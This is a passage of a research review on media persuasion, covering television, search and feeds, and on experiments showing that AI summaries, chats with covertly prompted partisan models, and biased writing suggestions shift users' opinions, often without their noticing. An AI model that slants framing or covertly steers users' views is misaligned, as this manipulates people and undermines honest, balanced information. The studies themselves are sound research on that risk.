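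Cultivation theory comes closest to the present worry about AI. George Gerbner, who developed it in the 1970s, thought that years of watching television slowly lead people to believe the world resembles what they see on it. Researchers test this by asking heavy and light viewers questions that have a "television answer", such as an exaggerated figure for violent crime. Simply Psychology's *Cultivation Theory* calls the difference between the two groups' answers the cultivation differential. In an example from the textbook site A First Look, heavy viewers thought 5% of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1% did.

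The typical gap is much smaller than that. Morgan and Shanahan, in *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, combined the studies available at the time and found an average correlation of .09 between viewing and beliefs. A later calculation from 3,842 estimates in 406 samples gives .107, with little change over the decades. If half of all people were heavy viewers and half gave the television answer, a correlation of about .1 would mean that about 55% of heavy viewers gave that answer, compared with 45% of light viewers.

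Television may not have caused even that small gap. People who are afraid to go out in the evening probably watch more of it, as do people who are ill or out of work. In 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald compared neighbourhoods in and around Toronto and found that the overall link between viewing and fear of crime disappeared once they accounted for the level of crime in each neighbourhood. Studies that follow the same people for years would help, but A First Look lists the lack of them as a main weakness of the theory. Researchers could not randomly assign children to grow up without television. AI researchers will have the same problem if they wait until everyone uses an assistant and then compare heavy users with light ones.

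### The natural experiments on Fox News

Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in about 20% of US towns. Which towns got it early seems to have been largely accidental, once researchers account for known differences between them, and this gave economists something close to random assignment. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had arrived.

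Many people in those towns never watched the channel, and some of its viewers would have voted Republican anyway. To estimate its effect on the remaining viewers, economists use a persuasion rate, which in simplified form is:

$$f=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

Here $y_T-y_C$ is the difference in Republican vote share between towns with and without the channel, $e_T-e_C$ is the difference in the share of people who watch it, and $y_0$ is the share who would have voted Republican without it. If the Republican vote rises by 0.5 points, the audience rises by 10 points, and half the voters would have voted Republican anyway, the persuasion rate is $0.005/0.10/0.5$, or 10%. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate a rate between 3% and 28%. The range is wide because the rate depends on who counts as a viewer. Counting everyone who ever watches gives a larger audience, and so a lower rate,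 than counting only regular viewers.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used Fox News's position in cable lineups to estimate its effect on voting. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the number has little to do with local politics. They estimate that watching Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched because of its position. They also found the channel's effect on presidential elections grew from 2000 to 2008, as its audience grew and its slant became more conservative.

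An effect of half a percentage point can decide a close election. It would overturn the insurance referendum imagined earlier, and George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by only 537 votes in 2000. These data are the best evidence for the accumulation view because they show that a one-sided source people used voluntarily moved votes over several years. They don't show whether each viewer's opinion kept drifting. DellaVigna and Kaplan say the effect could be permanent, or could be temporary because rational voters hadn't yet learned to allow for the channel's slant.

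### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Berkeley and Yale, looked more closely at what viewers learn. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little of its more liberal competitors. In September 2020 they paid 304 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN and left 459 others to watch as usual. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes to be paid, and they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

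The participants seemed hard to persuade. As Truth or Fiction notes, 92% called themselves Republicans, and they said they watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week. They had also heard Donald Trump attack CNN for years. Even so, after a month they were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail (Yale Alumni Magazine). Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a 100-point scale. But Broockman and Kalla told Picot that they found no effect on votes in the presidential election, and *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

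Broockman and Kalla explain the shifts by what they call partisan coverage filtering, which is emphasis framing on the scale of a whole channel. During the month, CNN spent 21,244 words on Trump's failures to protect Americans from the virus, while Fox News spent 2,086. Regular Fox viewers who switched to CNN learned things that Fox had barely mentioned, as well as hearing familiar facts presented differently. They came to doubt that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad, but they didn't like CNN any better, which suggests that people can learn from a source they distrust.

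Two months later, most of the group had gone back to Fox News and, by Lempinen's account, to their old opinions. Kalla, however, calls the later data inconclusive. The return to Fox also makes the result hard to interpret, because the effect of CNN may have faded by itself, as framing effects often do, or Fox may have pushed opinion back. Broockman and Kalla lean toward the second explanation, and write that a viewer's favourite channel constantly "replenishes" partisan beliefs. If they are right, a slanted source that somebody uses every day can keep influencing them even if the effect of each exposure fades. The finding also applies only to people willing to watch another channel for money, who may be more open-minded than most.

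### Campaign experiments

The pooled campaign experiments behind the limited-effects view come from Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). The average effect was zero, but the exceptions are more useful here. Campaigns could persuade people early in the year, though the effect had disappeared by Election Day. They could also persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. Their *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how an organisation called Working America ran small experiments early on to learn which voters were responding. In one state, choosing whom to talk to this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition.

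The average effect of zero also applies only to general elections, where a party label gives most people a reason to vote one way before they hear any arguments. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, which lack that label. The imaginary insurance referendum lacks it too, as do most questions people ask a chatbot.

The campaign experiments conflict less with the television studies than they seem to. The month of CNN didn't change presidential votes either, although it changed what people believed and how they rated Trump. Fox News did change votes, but by a fraction of a percentage point over four years, which a campaign experiment could easily miss. A researcher would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between them in an evenly split electorate. Knowing how people leaned beforehand reduces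 that number, but not to a few thousand. A doorstep conversation also lasts only a few minutes, while the paid viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN. So campaign experiments are good evidence that a few extra messages won't change a partisan's vote, but much weaker evidence about a source that someone consults every day.

### Persuasive technology and search engines

Writers on technology have argued that computers are more influential than broadcasting because they can respond to the person using them. B. J. Fogg, the Stanford researcher who named the field, defined its subject in *Persuasive Technology* (2003) as interactive computer systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour. He pointed out that a computer can be more persistent than a human persuader, store far more data and be present in more places. He also distinguished products made solely to persuade from those that do another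 job but contain small persuasive elements, which he called microsuasion. A summariser that leans toward one view of the insurance law resembles the second kind only if somebody designed it to lean. Fogg deliberately left out unintended effects, so his theory doesn't cover latent bias.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung went further in 2017 with the idea of a "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge makes one option easier to choose without forbidding the others, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The arrangement is the same for everyone until someone changes it. In a hypernudge, software watches how each person responds and keeps rearranging the options for that person. Yeung worried that people would find such influence hard to notice or contest. Her article makes a legal and ethical argument and does not measure how much people's opinions change.

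Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson measured how search rankings influence voters in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015). In their first experiments, people in San Diego used an imitation search engine to read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the rival, and a third saw a mixture. Afterwards, people tended to prefer the candidate whose pages had been at the top. Across five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters, Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more, often without people noticing the bias.

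That 20% is a relative increase in a candidate's supporters. If 50 of 100 people favour her before searching and 60 afterwards, support has risen by 20%, or 10 percentage points. The setting also contributed to the effect, because Americans know little about Australian politicians, the participants had no other source during the session, and the researchers asked for their opinions immediately. When Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with undecided voters during India's 2014 election, the effect was roughly 10%, still substantial but much smaller than in the laboratory.

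They and two colleagues replicated the effect in 2017, finding a shift of 39.0%. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22.1%, a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%, and alternating the pages for each side eliminated it. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), an independent study by Tim Draws and colleagues, found a different result. They gave people with mild opinions on five disputed topics a balanced set of results in more or less biased orders, and the order did not affect how far their opinions moved. People seemed to move toward whichever side made up most of what they read. Ranking may therefore matter mainly because it determines what people read, rather than because they treat a high position as a sign of truth. None of these experiments shows that a real search engine favours a candidate.

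### Experiments on social media feeds

During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months. In one experiment, they replaced the feed that Meta's algorithm selects with a chronological one. People spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but the researchers couldn't detect any effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Other experiments in the project reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and those didn't detectably change attitudes either. (Critics later objected that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so that the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been unusually tame.)

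Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that the Facebook researchers had tested the wrong change by turning the algorithm off, since removing it after years of use might do nothing if it had already influenced users. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier's team could test turning the algorithm on as well as off without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks.

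| Measure | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans stress | +4.7 percentage points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lack a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

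The last row suggests why the effects differ. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then keep appearing even in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. The small influence lasted because people had acted on it, whether or not they remembered a particular post.

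This evidence is good but not conclusive. The effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ in personality from the majority who had kept the default. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party identification and hostility toward the other party didn't change in either direction.

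Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did change participants' hostility, by choosing posts much more precisely. They wrote a browser extension that reordered a person's X feed as it loaded. A language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party and support for political violence. The extension either moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed or added more such posts. The study lasted ten days, with the feed changed for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Science published a version in 2025.

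People who saw less of this material rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. About 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts with about three years of rising hostility between the parties in the United States. The comparison helps readers picture 2 degrees, but it could mislead because they measured the shifts right after the treatment ended, and nobody knows how much of the change remained a month later. The extra anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling no longer showed up in the final survey.

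### How an AI assistant compares

An assistant shares some features with each of these older media, but the combination is new.

| Feature | Television news | Search engine | Social media feed | AI assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the topic | Editors | User | Platform and followed accounts | Usually the user |
| What people receive | One programme at a time | Links to many authors | Posts by many authors | One composed answer |
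| Visible author | Channel and presenter | Author of each page | Author of each post | Only the product's name |
| What the user does | Watches | Chooses links | Scrolls, follows, replies | Asks, replies, writes jointly |
| What the system determines | Content and wording | Mostly order | Selection and order | Content, order and wording |

Agenda-setting applies only partly to chatbots. An editor can put crime in front of people who weren't thinking about it, whereas chatbot users normally bring their own topics. When someone asks about an insurance law, for example, the assistant influences them through which aspects of the law it mentions. McCombs and others call the equivalent effect in news "attribute agenda-setting". A daily AI-written news digest would be much more like a front page, because it would also select the topics.

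The CNN experiment is more directly relevant. People learned the facts they came across and didn't make up for the ones they missed, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise when a chatbot selects the facts. But someone who reads ten AI summaries a day, at 20 seconds each, spends only about 23 minutes a week on them, compared with almost six hours of CNN, and most of the summaries will be about recipes or software. The potential audience for AI summaries is larger, though. According to PoliSciData, about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, while most US adults have read AI summaries in search results.

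Participants in the search experiments could scroll down to pages favouring the other candidate, but a person who reads only a chatbot's answer sees only the mix of views it contains. If Draws and colleagues are right that exposure matters more than order, a slanted answer should influence people more than a slanted ranking. A single answer also makes balance easier to achieve, because it can present both sides to a reader who would never have opened a second link.

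It is less clear how much the missing author matters. The accumulation view assumes that readers are less wary when they can't see who is trying to influence them. But the Fox viewers knew what CNN was, disliked it, and still changed some of their beliefs. Hiding the source may therefore add less influence than people fear, at least where the influence comes from new facts. It could matter more for wording, because a reader who knows that an article comes from a trade association may discount a phrase like "new paperwork for small firms".

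We can learn little about the effects of wording from research on television and social media feeds. Channels and algorithms changed which stories and posts people saw, so the facts, speakers and tone changed together. A chatbot can give two people the same facts about an insurance law in different words, and we can't tell from the earlier studies what effect that would have.

These studies offer even less evidence about joint writing, since watching television involves no writing. Older psychological research on this began with Irving Janis and Bert King (1954), who found that people who gave a talk defending a position often moved further toward it than people who only listened. Someone writing with an assistant that supplies half the sentences is somewhere between the speaker and the listener. The evidence on the accounts people followed on X points the same way, since influence lasted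 there when it led people to do something themselves.

The asymmetry on X also suggests that researchers should test AI by comparing people who are just starting to use an assistant with similar people who haven't started, rather than by taking a chatbot away from regular users for a few weeks. If regular users' opinions don't change when they lose the chatbot, it may have had no influence, or it may already have changed what they know, whom they read and which questions they ask. Comparing new users with non-users gets harder each year, however, because fewer people remain who have never used an assistant.

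## How AI summaries and answers change readers' opinions

Experiments on AI text can isolate framing better than the television studies could, because a researcher can ask a model for several versions of one text that differ in little besides framing. The main experiments so far have found average opinion shifts of roughly 2 to 11 points on a 100-point scale when people answer right after reading.

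### How an accurate summary can take a side

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a 1926 dock strike in the imaginary port of Halven. It might answer: "In March 1926, the shipping companies of Halven cut dockers' pay by 12%, and 4,000 men stopped work. The strikers ran kitchens that fed their families. After nine days, troops occupied the port and the men went back." Another chatbot might answer: "In March 1926, a strike closed the port of Halven for nine days, and the price of bread rose by a fifth. The strike committee, which included several communists, turned down two offers of arbitration. The men went back having won nothing."

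Every sentence in both answers could be true. The second leaves out the pay cut, so its reader never learns what the strike was about, and the first leaves out the bread. The first answer also opens with something the companies did, which makes the strike look like a response. The grammar also affects who seems responsible. In the first answer companies cut and troops occupy, while in the second a strike closes a port and a committee turns down offers. Neither answer uses a loaded adjective, but it would be easy to add one, and people would disagree about whether to call the strike "orderly" or "crippling".

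The writer also chooses how certain to sound. "The strike failed because the public turned against it" gives the reader a settled fact, and "some historians think the public turned against it" gives a suggestion. (If historians do disagree, the confident version is close to being false, so a fact-checker might catch this one.)

A model can slant a summary without being asked to. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which AI summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. Language models tend to give more weight to the beginning of a text, so a review that opens with praise and ends with a complaint about the battery can be summarized as positive. The study's 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. The effect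 is large, but the sample is small, and few people have firm opinions about products such as headphones.

### The experiment on history summaries

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an unrequested slant affects political opinions. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers walked out for several days. The other was a campaign begun in 1968 by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front. The students demanded courses on the histories of ethnic minorities, and their campaign led universities to create Ethnic Studies departments.

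Some participants read Wikipedia's account of both events, lightly edited for length. The rest read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in one of three versions. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of survey answers typical of a liberal or a conservative. All the versions kept to the facts. After each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should advance social justice. Their answers produced a score from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

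| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.00 |

The intervals are rough calculations from the published effect sizes and assume four groups of equal size. All three differences are statistically significant, though two of them only just. (The liberal difference is 0.21 rather than 0.20 because of rounding.)

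The default summary's effect is small, with a standardized size (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 times out of 100. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a move from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. This makes it sound larger than it is, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5, the halfway point between those labels. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in someone who often uses chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how long each shift lasts.

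The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts: 0.21 for liberals, 0.18 for moderates and 0.19 for conservatives. The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 and had no significant effect on liberals or moderates. The default summaries had no significant effect within any group, despite an overall shift of 0.10. The groups were small enough that each could have moved by about 0.10 without the analysis detecting it. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, and found moderate support for no effect in each group, which conflicts with the overall shift. The default result is therefore less secure than the result for liberal framing, even though it matters most for the accumulation view.

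It is unclear why the conservative text worked only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have conflicted with the model's leanings and produced a weaker text. It is also possible that liberals and moderates resisted it. When the researchers had GPT-4o summarise a wider range of similar events, including race riots and anti-union protests, the default framing again tended to be liberal, though they didn't test those texts on readers.

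### Wikipedia as a yardstick

The comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two texts had different effects, but not that the AI text departed from neutrality, because nobody established that Wikipedia's text was neutral. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so GPT-4o may have moved readers to the left, Wikipedia may have moved them to the right, or both may have moved them to the left by different amounts. The middle of the scale isn't a neutral baseline either, because a score of 3 only means a moderate answer to those particular questions.

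Measuring from the midpoint between the deliberately liberal and deliberately conservative summaries, about 3.52, gives a different result. The default summary scored about 0.05 above that midpoint and Wikipedia about 0.05 below it, so by this measure they lean equally far in opposite directions. The midpoint isn't a neutral baseline either, since GPT-4o may just be worse at writing conservative history.

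In *Generating the Past*, a companion paper, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) say they don't believe any source can be unbiased, Wikipedia included. They chose Wikipedia for comparison because people use it to learn about history, which is a good reason. If a chatbot's answer replaces a visit to Wikipedia, the difference in opinion between readers of the two texts is the change that the replacement causes, whichever text is fairer. If the answer replaces a documentary, or if the person would otherwise have read nothing, the change could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

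### Slanted summaries that teach well

The companion paper is about what readers remembered. In its first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a blog post by University of Washington experts or a ChatGPT summary. Summary readers answered more factual questions correctly, with a standardized difference of 0.48, but this was an easy test for ChatGPT because the researchers had given it the questions and answers in advance. The second experiment, apparently with the same 1,912 people as the opinion study, used questions that all the texts could answer. Summary readers again scored higher, this time compared with Wikipedia readers, and the difference was also 0.48. That is more than three times the size of the default summary's effect on opinion.

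Karell and colleagues found no significant difference between people who were told that an AI had written the text and people who weren't. Readers also learned more from the slanted summaries than from Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative summary did slightly better than readers of the other two. Someone who judges a chatbot by whether she learns true things from it will rightly conclude that it works well, but she won't know from this whether the text is slanted.

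The memory results also make the opinion results harder to interpret. The AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles and were easier to read, so part of the 0.10 shift may have come from readers taking in more of two stories whose main characters are strikers and student protesters. Easier reading can't explain all the changes in opinion, though, because the conservative summary was also easy to remember and moved opinion the other way.

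### Detail and tone

The history summaries differed in content as well as tone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the two separately. Each of their 304 participants judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100. The participants then read an AI response and could move the slider. The measure of influence was

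$$\text{belief shift}=a\,(x_p-x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the rating before the response, $x_p$ is the rating after it, and $a$ is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who goes from 60 to 45 after the AI argues against a claim has shifted 15 points toward the AI, and has also changed sides.

Some responses contained one fact and one source, and others contained at least two of each and statistics. The same underlying content appeared in a hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly") tone.

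People's opinions shifted by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Extra detail added about 3.7 points. Detailed responses and plain ones also made people more likely to change sides, but emphatic ones did not. The gap between plain and emphatic responses is less certain than the others because the analysis compares each only with hedged responses. When Wu and colleagues gave the model no instruction about tone, it wrote plainly, which was the style that shifted opinions most.

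Much of this movement was reasonable, since it makes sense to move further when given more evidence and to discount an answer that expresses uncertainty. On the factual claims, where people moved furthest, the AI was always right and participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The sample was also unusually receptive, since 94% had at least moderate trust in AI. Even so, people moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases, partly because they sometimes misread which side it was on. This variation is lost when an experiment reports only the average shift.

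### Short chats with a biased model

Chatbot users can ask follow-up questions, which might let them notice a slant or might expose them to more of it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. For roughly two-thirds of them, a hidden instruction gave the model a liberal or conservative bias. Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, quotes one of these instructions: "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat."

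In one task, participants discussed obscure topics with a model, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. They mostly used the model as a search engine. About 81% began by asking it to explain what the topic was, and only about 6% wanted its opinion. The average conversation had five exchanges.

Talking to the partisan models shifted people's opinions, including those of people whose party disagreed with the model. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one, though the interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 5.4. Republicans moved in the liberal direction after talking to the liberal model about the same topics.

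On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction. This is surprising because the neutral model refused to take a stance on 76% of the items in a political quiz. It may have had a latent bias, or people may tend to support these policies, such as a wildlife law, once they know what they do. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that learned about the topics without an AI.

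In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They made a proposal, got feedback from the model and revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3) and raised education's by 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4). All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

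The researchers had GPT-4 label the budget conversations and checked a sample of its labels by hand. The biased models didn't use significantly different persuasion techniques from the neutral one, but they framed the budget differently. The conservative model talked about the safety of citizens, for example, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. Fisher and colleagues conclude that the bias works through framing. Their evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the models also gave advice, and 48% of participants asked for the model's view of the budget. Taking advice you asked for is different from the unnoticed influence that worries people about summaries. About half the participants in the biased groups recognised the bias, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as the others', although the groups were too small to settle this.

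### Summaries in search results

Search summaries reach many more people than political chats do. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans an imitation search page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve short results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

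On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the page alone did (95% interval about 0.20 to 0.55), and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable (about 0.22 to 0.58). Harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while benefit summaries had no detectable effect on either. Harm summaries changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle.

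The summaries contained only information already in the twelve results, and people spent about as long on the page with or without them. This is a problem for the view that framing has little effect without new evidence, which Dan Williams's position seems to imply. Williams could reply that many participants probably read the summary and skimmed the rest, so in practice they saw different evidence. That is quite likely, but people also use search engines this way.

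The experiment was also artificial because the links didn't work, the sources were fictitious, and some summaries contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) studied real searches, using a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from some users for two weeks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, 1,065 people took part, and the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% on the searches where they appeared. The summaries also raised the share of those searches that ended without a click from 54% to 72%. The study measured clicks and satisfaction, not opinions, but it suggests that people often read only the summary.

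People may see fewer political summaries than the overall figures suggest. WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an audit of 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. An AI summary appeared for nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions, but for only 7.5% of political searches. About 11% of the claims that the auditors could check were unsupported or contradicted by the cited pages. Few readers are likely to notice this, and the citations may make the summaries more persuasive. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and references increased trust in AI search answers even when they were wrong.

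### One reading of an unfamiliar topic

Putting the results on a common scale makes them easier to compare, although the experiments asked different questions and used different control groups.

| Experiment | Comparison | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI summary and Wikipedia | 2.5 |
| Shu and colleagues | Liberal and conservative AI summaries | About 8 |
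| Xu and colleagues | One-sided search summary and no summary | 7.5 to 8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Before and after an AI comment on an opinion | 10.9 |

The smallest number in the table is the only one for a slant that nobody requested. The others measure the effect of text written by an AI that was asked to take a side. A skilled human writer might well match those effects, but none of these experiments compared the AI with a skilled writer given the same task.

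All of these shifts would probably be smaller on subjects that people know well. Wu and colleagues found that people with weaker initial beliefs moved further, and Xu and colleagues found that benefit summaries had more effect on people who were less familiar with the issue. Researchers often choose obscure topics for this reason, so a result about covenant marriage may not carry over to gun control. But people look things up because they don't know about them, so obscure topics may be closer to ordinary use than they seem.

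The small number of texts is a more serious limit. Shu and colleagues tested 1,912 readers but only two events, with one default summary of each. Their result would probably be similar with another 1,912 Americans, but it could easily differ with other events, such as a tax revolt or a religious revival. It could also differ with another model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more neutral answers to everyday political questions than five other models did.

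Participants also read more carefully than most people do. The history study excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a text, while someone on a phone may spend five seconds on a search summary. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. Everyone gave their opinion within minutes of reading, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect remained a week later.

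Agarwal and Sen's browser extension could help with several of these problems. A researcher could use it to hide the summaries in people's own searches for several months, or to replace them with more balanced ones, and then ask those people about the subjects they had looked up. Participants would also find it hard to guess the purpose, since more than 95% of the people whose summaries the extension hid noticed no change.

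## How AI writing suggestions change writers' opinions

Email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish sentences, so a slant in the suggestions can end up in the user's own writing. In experiments with deliberately biased assistants, writers' opinions also shifted toward the assistant's position, in one case by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested words.

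### One suggestion, step by step

Suppose a woman is writing a post about a new law on insurance for delivery riders. She types "The new insurance law is" and pauses. After about a second, the program sends her text to a language model, perhaps with instructions she can't see. The model predicts a likely continuation, which appears in grey after her cursor: "a burden on small firms, which will pass the cost on to their customers."

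If she presses the tab key, the suggestion becomes part of her post. She might then soften it to "a burden on some small firms", which still presents the law as a cost. Or she might reject it and type "good for riders, whatever small firms say about the cost". She would then be taking the opposite side but still writing about costs, when she may have been about to describe a cousin who broke his wrist on a delivery before the suggestion appeared.

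For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant that made opinionated suggestions. They replayed each session on screen so the writers could say what they had been thinking. Many had stopped working out what they thought and started checking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort. They often accepted a sentence because it didn't contradict them, or because it was so well written that it seemed to come from an expert. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Two said they eventually pressed tab to accept suggestions without reading them in full.

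Others resisted the suggestions by deleting sentences that were too negative or didn't match their experience, and a trained writer typed quickly so that no suggestion would have time to appear. When people edited a suggestion, though, they usually kept its main idea, and some who disagreed with it wrote a counterargument on the same subject. Most felt in control because they could delete anything, but Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers didn't choose which ideas they were shown.

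### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of latent persuasion in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*. They argue that a model makes some opinions easier to express by producing them more often than others. The name is slightly confusing because the researchers prompted the model to be biased, and the bias was latent only in that the writers couldn't see the instructions.

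Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third, the control group, wrote alone. The rest used an assistant whose suggestions supported either a positive or a negative answer. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. A separate group of 500 people then judged which side each sentence took.

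The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The standardized effect on the posts was 0.5, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Few people simply let the assistant write for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and accepted only 11.5% whole.

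The effect on opinions was less than half the effect on the posts, with standardized effects of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Reading the liberal history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested had a standardized effect of about 0.3, so the 2023 experiment gives no reason to think that writing with a biased assistant changes minds more than reading a slanted text does.

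Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those who disagreed with it the figure was 30%. (These two groups are approximate, because the researchers asked people about their earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already affected their answers.)

### The 2026 experiments

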